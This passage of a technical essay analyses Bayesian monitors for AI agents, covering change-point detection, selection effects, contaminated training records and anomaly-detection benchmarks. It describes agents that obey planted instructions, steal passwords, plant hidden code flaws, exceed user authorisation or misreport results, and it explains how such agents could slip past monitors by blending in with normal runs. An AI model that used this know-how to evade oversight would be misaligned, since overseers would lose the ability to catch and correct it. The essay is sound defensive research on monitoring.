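A count of bad actions can also miss unsafe policies. If an AI model has learned to break rules whenever a task seems impossible, it has that policy in every run, including the many where the task seems possible. The prior for such a flaw should be a probability about the model, shared by all its runs. Danger from planted instructions varies from run to run, so a base rate per run makes more sense in that case.

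### When an agent turns unsafe during a run

So far, the prior has covered only agents that are safe or unsafe from the first step. An agent can also start safe and turn unsafe, for instance when it reads an attacker's instructions. In the 1960s, the mathematician Albert Shiryaev studied how to detect such a change in the simplest case, where the chance of a change is the same at every step.

Let ρ be the chance that a safe agent turns unsafe at any given step, and suppose that it never turns back. If p is the probability that the agent is safe, then before the next action this falls to (1 − ρ)p, and the probability that it is unsafe rises to 1 − p + ρp. Let R be the odds that the agent is unsafe, which are (1 − p)/p. Dividing the two new probabilities gives odds of (R + ρ)/(1 − ρ). Bayes' rule then takes account of the action:

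new R = [(R + ρ) / (1 − ρ)] × [π_U(a | s) / π_N(a | s)]

With ρ = 0, this is the ordinary update, and a long enough period of good behaviour can bring R as close to zero as we like. With any higher ρ, the monitor also adds a small amount to R at every step. For the thief model, an ordinary step multiplies R by about 0.91, so R settles at about ten times ρ, where each step's decrease equals the amount added.

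Suppose the prior probability that the agent is safe is 0.999. The agent takes 100 steps in the usual proportions but without any network calls, then makes two network calls in a row. The table shows how the probability of safety depends on ρ.

| Chance of turning unsafe per step | Chance of turning unsafe within 100 steps | Safety after 100 ordinary steps | Safety after two network calls |
|---|---|---|---|
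| 0 | 0 | Above 0.9999 | Above 0.9999 |
| 0.00001 | 0.1% | 0.9999 | 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 0.999 | 0.90 |
| 0.001 | 10% | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 63% | 0.90 | 0.07 |

If a monitor ignores the possibility that the agent changes during a run, the two network calls barely lower its estimate that the agent is safe, because the earlier steps provide so much evidence of safety. Allowing for change fixes this, which seems a strong reason to include it, but the estimate then depends on ρ, the probability of turning unsafe at each step, which is as hard to estimate as the original prior. If one 100-step run in 1,000 turns unsafe, ρ is about 0.00001, and it takes four network calls in a row to bring the probability of safety below 0.5.

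Shiryaev proved that if each false alarm carries a fixed penalty and each step of delay carries another, the best rule is to raise the alarm as soon as the probability that a change has happened passes a fixed threshold. The proof assumes that ρ and the behaviour before and after the change are known.

A constant ρ is also unrealistic. An agent can't obey planted instructions before it has read them, and an agent that intends to steal may wait until it has found a password. The designer could set ρ higher just after the agent opens a web page from an unknown source, and close to zero while it runs tests. This makes better use of what people know about how agents go wrong, but the designer has to guess several values instead of one.

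### When the company selects or trains agents to pass

A company may also use a test to decide which agents to deploy, and this changes the prior for the agents it deploys. Suppose 10% of newly trained agents are safe, and a test passes 90% of safe agents and 10% of unsafe ones. Out of 100 agents, nine safe and nine unsafe agents pass, so an agent that has passed has a 50% chance of being safe.

If the company discards every agent that fails and trains a fresh one by a different method, the 50% probability of safety still applies to the first agent that passes, provided each method has its own 10% chance of working. Suppose the company instead keeps training the same agent until it passes. If unsafe agents can learn to pass without becoming safe, nearly all of them eventually will. A pass is then almost no evidence of safety, and the probability goes back to about 10%.

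This is the strongest reason not to reward an agent for looking normal to its own monitor. Training might also make the agent safer, which would raise the probability above 10%, but we can't tell from the pass alone whether that has happened.

Discarding failures has a weakness too, because the training methods may succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every method produces a safe agent and a 90% chance that none does. An agent that passes at the first attempt then has a 50% chance of being safe, but this falls to 10% if another agent failed first, because the failure was evidence that none of the methods works. A company that reports the pass but not the earlier failures therefore omits relevant evidence.

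Selection also changes which unsafe agents are left. Suppose that 90% of candidate repository agents are safe, 5% are ordinary thieves and 5% are the single-minded kind that mostly reads and seldom uses the network. The company watches each candidate for 100 steps and rejects any that makes more than three network calls. This removes 99% of the ordinary thieves but only 28% of the single-minded ones. The prior probability that a remaining agent is safe rises to 0.96, but almost every unsafe agent left is single-minded. If a monitor still uses the ordinary thief as its unsafe model, the probability of safety it assigns to these single-minded agents will, on average, rise the longer it watches them.

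### Measuring the base rate

Much of the disagreement about the prior would end if companies reviewed a random sample of real runs. If they review only flagged runs, they can't learn how many unsafe runs the monitor missed. A random sample of 3,000 runs would have a 95% chance of including at least one unsafe run if the base rate were one in 1,000, but only a 26% chance if it were one in 10,000. Companies could also add staged unsafe runs to the sample to measure how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers catch half, companies need to review twice as many runs for the same precision.

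The company could separately test whether evidence outweighs the prior by using simulated unsafe agents. It would run the monitor twice on each agent, starting with a prior probability of safety of 0.9 in one run and 0.999 in the other, and record when each run raises the alarm. If both raise it before the agent does any harm, the choice between those priors doesn't matter for that agent. If only the run with the 0.9 prior raises it in time, the company has to choose between missing the harm and accepting more false alarms.

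A random sample of runs can't reveal an agent that will act unsafely only when it gets an opportunity that hasn't yet come up, because its runs so far would look safe to both the reviewers and the monitor. For such agents, people who disagree about the prior will keep disagreeing until someone finds a test that provides that opportunity.

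## Whether unusual behaviour is unsafe behaviour

The designer learns the model of normal behaviour from records of ordinary runs, but every method so far has treated it as a model of safe behaviour. This can misclassify behaviour, because an agent can do something harmless that nobody has recorded, or do harm in a way that closely resembles the records.

### Four kinds of run

Suppose the repository agent does four jobs of twenty steps each. In the first, it fixes a bug. In the second, it updates all the project's software packages, a request no user has made before. In the third, it sends passwords to an outside server. In the fourth, it fixes another bug but plants a flaw in the code that would let an intruder in. The table gives the probability that the agent is acting safely in each job, using a prior of 0.99 and the password thief as the unsafe model.

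| Run | Reads, writes, test runs, network calls | Probability of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes a bug (normal and safe) | 12, 5, 3, 0 | 0.9985 |
| Updates packages (unusual but safe) | 8, 4, 3, 5 | 0.004 |
| Sends passwords out (unusual and unsafe) | 8, 4, 3, 5 | 0.004 |
| Fixes a bug and plants a flaw (normal-looking but unsafe) | 12, 5, 3, 0 | 0.9985 |

The monitor is right about the ordinary bug fix and the theft, and badly wrong about the other two.

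I gave the runs matching counts, but a more detailed log wouldn't necessarily distinguish them. Suppose the log also includes the address of every server the agent contacts. Neither the new package server nor the thief's server appears in the records of normal behaviour, so the model assigns both the same small probability. The addresses help only if somebody can tell which unfamiliar ones are dangerous.

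The two mistakes have different causes. The monitor misjudges the package update because it underestimates how likely a safe agent is to act that way. Any safe agent with that task would make several network calls, but the records contain no such task. The same error occurs when an agent finds a better method, such as locating a bug with one search instead of thirty reads. With the planted flaw, even a correct model of unsafe behaviour would leave the probability that the agent is safe at 0.99, because a saboteur who works this way takes the same kinds of action as an honest agent.

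A designer can allow for new tasks by adding a vague component to the normal model. Suppose 2% of safe runs are of a new kind, and the designer describes these runs with the model that averages over constant policies. The probability that the package update is safe then rises from 0.004 to 0.44, but the probability that the password theft is safe also rises to 0.44.

In the extreme case, a run is so strange that only the vague components give it any real probability. If the safe and unsafe models share the same vague component, it cancels and leaves

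Bayes factor = share of safe runs that are of a new kind / share of unsafe runs that are of a new kind

If 2% of safe runs and 20% of unsafe runs are unusual, the Bayes factor for safety is 0.1, and seeing an unusual run lowers the probability of safety from 0.99 to 0.91. If the two shares are equal, unusual behaviour is no evidence of whether a run is safe. The designer can estimate the share for safe runs by checking how often last month's safe runs departed from earlier ones, but the share for unsafe runs is another guess about how unsafe agents behave.

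### When the normal records contain unsafe runs

So far the records have contained only safe runs, but someone has to ensure that. Suppose 5% of the runs recorded as normal came from password thieves. The damage is modest if the normal model consists of four fixed probabilities. The learned rate of network calls rises from 1% to 1.45%, and evidence against a thief builds up at 0.112 nats per step instead of 0.145.

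A more flexible model suffers more, because it can learn the thief's habits as one of several normal patterns. Let c be the share of thieves in the records. A model that learns the mixture perfectly gives

P(run | normal model) = (1 − c) × P(run | safe policy) + c × P(run | thief)

The trajectory's likelihood under the model of normal behaviour is at least c times its likelihood under the thief model, so the Bayes factor for safety can't fall below c. If c = 0.05 and the prior probability of safety is 0.99, the posterior probability never drops below 0.83, however long the agent keeps stealing.

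The result is worse for a company that trains its monitor on an unsorted archive of real runs. The share of unsafe runs in the records, c, is then also the base rate, so the prior odds of safety are (1 − c)/c. Multiplying these by a Bayes factor of at least c gives posterior odds of at least 1 − c. Even with a perfect model of the thief, the monitor's probability of safety can never fall much below one half, because its model of normal behaviour was trained partly on thieves' runs.

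### The case for treating unusual behaviour as unsafe

Despite these problems, there is a good argument for using unusualness as a proxy for danger. A company that has seen thousands of similar runs do no visible harm has reason to expect the next such run to be harmless, but this reason doesn't extend to a run unlike any of them. A monitor that flags unusual behaviour can also catch failures that nobody thought to list.

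Oh and Iyengar (2019), in *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied this idea to agents that might be pursuing a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the reward, which is how much the agent values each action in each state, from the agent's behaviour. In their version, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to exp(total reward), so an action with an unusually low reward counts as an anomaly. Their neural network has ten outputs, each trained on a different resample of the data. In one variant, the monitor raises an alarm only if the outputs roughly agree.

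The researchers tested the method on the movements of ten people, with a separate model for each. The anomalies were mostly other people's trips, along with some odd detours that the researchers labelled by hand. When anomalies made up 10% of the test data, the simpler variant caught 85% of them, and 31% of its alarms were correct. The best competing method, a neural network that learns to reconstruct normal sequences, caught 72%, and 20% of its alarms were correct. In a test on taxis in Porto, trips of more than 50 minutes counted as anomalies. The researchers cut these trips short so that length alone wouldn't identify them. The method caught 57% of them, and 92% of its alarms were correct.

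That method has to generate new trajectories while it learns. Wang, Erfani and colleagues (2024), in *OIL-AD*, needed only recorded normal runs. Their neural network learns to predict what a normal agent would do next, and its scores for the possible actions serve as estimates of their value. The monitor then computes two numbers over a window of recent steps:

- how far the agent's actions fall short of the highest-scoring ones
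- how steadily the value of the agent's situation rises, as it should when an agent is approaching its goal

A standard algorithm draws a boundary around the pairs of numbers from normal runs, and the monitor flags any window that falls outside it.

*OIL-AD* states as its main assumption that every sequence is either normal or anomalous, but not both. If "anomalous" meant "unsafe", this assumption would rule out both the package update and the planted flaw.

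| Test | Anomalies | Anomalies caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated moon landing | Less skilled agents | 100% | 99.6% |
| Simulated moon landing | Noise in the recorded states | 99% | 97% |
| Taxis in Chengdu | Detours | 84% | 77% |
| Taxis in Chengdu | Random moves | 82% | 79% |
| Ships off southern Australia | Detours | 64% | 29% |
| Ships off southern Australia | Noise in the recorded states | 76% | 33% |

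The method was almost perfect on the moon landing test, where every normal agent has the same goal and the data contain no noise. Most of its alarms were false on the ship test, where ships have many destinations and no roads to follow. A coding agent's goal changes with each user's request, so it is probably more like the ships. The researchers also tuned every method for its best score on these tests, which a monitor without labelled anomalies couldn't do.

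More importantly, neither paper measured harm. A long taxi ride across Porto is harmless, and Oh and Iyengar point out that not every detour is anomalous. *OIL-AD* opens with the example of a ship that leaves the shortest route, possibly because of bad weather, in which case the unusual route is the safer one.

Oh and Iyengar also argue that their Bayesian approach tolerates a few anomalies in the training data. This would matter a great deal for contaminated records, but their experiments varied the share of anomalies only in the test data.

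### Attacks that look ordinary

Language-model agents provide a harder test. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) introduces a collection of 12,536 synthetic runs in which agents handle email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical records. In 5,536 of them, the agent follows instructions that an attacker has planted. In one example, a user asks a banking agent about a loan. A routine fee lookup returns a made-up security policy, and the agent registers the attacker as a payee.

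The collection also has 1,500 runs in which the agent notices planted instructions and refuses to follow them, and 1,500 "hard negatives", which are harmless but look suspicious. In one hard negative, an email asks for a document to be sent to the company's own audit address, and the agent's summary mentions a transfer of $5,000.

Pinjari and Saint-Germain gave a simple classifier six features of each run, such as its length, the number of suspicious words and whether the agent sent anything to an address outside the user's organisation and contacts. The classifier ignored the order of events. It caught 55.4% of the attacks overall, but the rate varied with the kind of attack.

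| Kind of run | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| The attacker controls every later step | 88.0% |
| The agent takes one harmful step amid its normal work | 23.1% |
| The agent obeys for one or two steps, then recovers | 8.2% |
| The agent refuses the planted instructions | 18.7% |
| Hard negative | 11.6% |
| Ordinary harmless run | 10.5% |

When agents refused an attack, the classifier flagged them more than twice as often as when they briefly obeyed one. It flagged brief obedience no more often than ordinary harmless work, so for those attacks an alarm was not evidence of danger.

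The researchers made the classifier crude on purpose, so these figures aren't an upper limit on what a monitor can do. The neural network that Abbasi and colleagues tested on the same collection did better. But both detectors learned from labelled attacks. A monitor with only normal records would have to find one or two bad steps in an otherwise ordinary run without having seen an example of one.

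*AgentDrift* gives stronger evidence that suspicious-looking behaviour can be safe. At least one of 26 suspicious words or phrases appeared in 97% of hard negatives and 95% of refused attacks, but in only 71% of successful attacks. A language model used to check the collection rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 hard negatives, typically because they contained suspicious content. People who read 1,200 runs from across the collection in full found 99.6% of the labels correct.

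However, the hard negatives differ somewhat from the package update. They contain alarming words, but only 10% involve an outside recipient, about the same share as in ordinary harmless runs. Pinjari and Saint-Germain plan to add cases in which a user legitimately asks the agent to send data outside the organisation, which would be a better test of unusual but safe behaviour.

The way the researchers generated the data could also distort tests of a monitor built from normal runs. In four of the five domains, most of the invented users and companies appear only in harmless runs or only in attacks, and looking up the user and contacts in the training data identified attacks with 93% to 98% accuracy. A monitor that had seen only the harmless runs might therefore score well by noticing unfamiliar names. The researchers recommend hiding the names or testing on users who don't appear in the training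 data.

### Unsafe steps without an attacker

An attacker gives the agent a foreign goal, which might show in its behaviour. But *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) covers runs with honest users, working tools and no attacker. It contains 430 risky runs and 166 safe ones, with an average length of 24 steps. The risky runs include 978 risky steps of five kinds.

| What goes wrong | Example |
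|---|---|
| The agent exceeds what the user authorised | It books a hotel when the user only asked for a comparison |
| It relies on tools or permissions it doesn't have | It tries to edit a document that it can only read |
| It misreports facts | It gives a price of $90 when the tool returned $120 |
| It skips a necessary check | It transfers money without confirming the account |
| It loses track of what has happened | It reports that an email was sent when sending failed |

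These mistakes are a problem for the proxy because an agent may make them regularly. If it usually transfers money without confirming the account, this will count as normal in the records, and an agent that stops to confirm will look unusual. Most of these transfers will still go to the right account, so nobody will have a reason to remove those runs from the records.

Reviewing the records helps but won't catch everything. In *HINTBench*, people trained on the researchers' guidelines found 89% of the risky steps, even though an answer within three steps of the right one counted as correct. The best language models found about 66%. The people correctly judged whether a whole run was risky 93% of the time, and the best model did so 85% of the time.

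Judging a run while it is still going is harder. The researchers cut each risky run off just after its first risky action and mixed these with the beginnings of an equal number of safe runs. The best accuracy was 67%, compared with 50% for guessing.

*HINTBench* also leaves out ordinary errors that have no serious consequences. Skipping a confirmation is a safety failure before a large payment, but might be a trivial lapse before a calendar reminder. How often an action appears in the records does not indicate how much damage it can do.

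This evidence can't show how often real agents make these mistakes, because 400 of the risky runs were made by altering safe ones. Another 30 were based on patterns from audits of office agents, which suggests that the mistakes do happen. The tests covered language models that were told what to look for, and safety classifiers, but no monitor that had learned from normal runs alone. The results therefore weaken the assumption that ordinary runs are safe, but they don't measure how such a monitor would perform.

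### Stating what counts as unsafe

One could instead define unsafe outcomes directly, rather than use unusualness as a stand-in for them. *ProbGuard*, which forecasts whether a run will stay safe, has an expert define the unsafe states. Suppose a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The monitor tracks facts such as whether the stove is on and where the robot is. If the estimated probability of staying safe falls to 0.86, below a threshold of 0.9, the monitor adds a warning to the robot's instructions so that the robot can turn the stove off before it leaves.

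In tests with household agents, these warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, while the agents completed 80% as many tasks as they had without a monitor. A stricter version that stopped the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agents completed even fewer tasks.

The researchers also tried the method on seven simulated driving scenarios that ended in a collision or a broken traffic law. It gave a warning before every violation. With a threshold of 0.3, the average warning time ranged from 0.01 seconds, which is too short to be useful, to 16 seconds. With a threshold of 0.7, it ranged from 0.8 to 39 seconds.

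For the repository agent, the designer might define the unsafe state as "a password has left the company". The package update would then raise no alarm, however many network calls it needed, unless the agent had handled passwords. This clearly improves on the model of normal behaviour, but the planted flaw would still go unnoticed unless the designer had listed that as an unsafe state too.

The method also needs to know how often agents move from safe states to unsafe ones, and records of safe runs contain no such moves. *ProbGuard* normally fills gaps by adding 1 to the count of every possible transition. Suppose the records contain 200 steps an agent took after reading a password file, and three next states are possible, one of them unsafe. The estimated chance of moving to the unsafe state is 1/203, or about 0.5% per step. If the agent remains in that situation for another fifty steps,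 the estimated probability of staying safe is 0.78. With 20,000 recorded steps instead of 200, it would be 0.9975. The forecast therefore depends on how many steps the company recorded, even though the records contain no information about how dangerous the agent is.

*ProbGuard* avoided this difficulty in its driving tests by learning each model from 30 runs of scenarios known to produce violations. A monitor with only safe records can use *ProbGuard*'s explicit definition of harm, but it needs another source for the probability of reaching that harm.

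### Evidence from outside the action sequence

Another reply is to keep the question about the agent's policy but give the monitor more evidence. Some of this evidence is easy to collect. In *AgentDrift*, the agent sent something to an outside recipient in 54% of attacked runs and 10% of ordinary harmless ones. Learning that a run has an outside recipient multiplies the odds of safety by 0.10/0.537, or about 0.19, which lowers a prior of 0.99 to 0.95. To use this fact, the monitor needs the user's list of contacts, which isn't in a record of action frequencies. The evidence is also far from conclusive, because a third of the attacks involved neither an outside recipient nor an outside web address.

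A more ambitious approach uses the agent's activations, the numbers inside a neural network as it processes its input. Pinjari and Saint-Germain describe a 2024 method by Abdelnabi and colleagues as the closest forerunner of their own. It measures how a language model's activations change after the model reads a block of text, to detect whether planted instructions have drawn it away from its task. Abdelnabi and colleagues also released more than 500,000 texts with and without planted instructions, so this work too has labelled examples of attacks.

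A monitor without such examples could average the activations from safe runs into a "normal prototype", then measure how far a new run departs from it. In terms of Bayes' rule, the activations contribute one more factor:

Bayes factor = Bayes factor from the actions × P(activations | actions, safe) / P(activations | actions, unsafe)

This factor can differ from 1 even when the actions look ordinary. An agent that knows it is planting a flaw might process the code differently from one that is only fixing a bug. If so, activations could reveal a planted flaw that the action counts can't.

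But the new factor also has an unsafe term in its denominator, which can't be estimated from safe runs alone. Distance from the prototype is another measure of how unusual a run is. A new task would probably change the activations as well as the actions, so the package update could look unusual in both. If the prototype came from contaminated records, it would include the activations of unsafe agents. Activations seem worth adding when a company has access to them, but the company would still need to show that unusual runs are unsafe.

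### Varying novelty and harm separately

An experiment could settle much of this dispute by varying novelty and harm independently. Researchers would train the monitor only on safe runs of familiar tasks and fix its alarm threshold before the test. They would then measure how often the monitor raises an alarm in each of four groups of runs: familiar and safe, familiar and harmful, novel and safe, and novel and harmful.

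| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar task | Fixes a bug | Fixes a bug and plants a flaw |
| New task | Updates packages | Updates packages and sends passwords out |

Comparing harmful with harmless runs on equally familiar tasks shows whether the monitor responds to harm, and comparing new with familiar tasks among only harmless or only harmful runs shows whether it responds to novelty. Suppose it flags 5% of harmless runs on familiar tasks, 60% of harmless runs on new tasks and 62% of harmful runs on new tasks. If a test compared only the first and last groups, the monitor would appear to detect harm well, but 55 of the 57 percentage points between them would come from the new task.

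Existing tests cover parts of the table. The taxi and ship experiments varied how unusual the behaviour was, but not whether it was harmful. *HINTBench* made most of its risky runs from safe ones, so it varies harm while keeping the tasks similar. Abbasi and colleagues varied novelty by hiding the names of the agent's tools. False alarms jumped, which suggests that novelty alone can have a very large effect.

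Each harmful run should be paired with a harmless one that has the same task, tools and names, so that the harmful step is the only difference. With 400 runs in each group, a rise in the alarm rate from 5% to 10% would be about 2.7 times its standard error, so the experiment needn't be very large. The researchers could also repeat it with harmful runs making up 1% and then 5% of the training records, to measure the damage from contamination.

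The proxy would be useful if harm sharply raised the alarm rate on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks, while novelty alone hardly changed it. If harm raised the rate only on familiar tasks, a company could rely on the monitor for those and have a person check the rest. The proxy would fail if the monitor flagged the planted flaws no more often than the ordinary bug fixes. The results would mean little unless the people who write the harmful runs first studied the normal records and tried to blend in, as a capable unsafe agent might.
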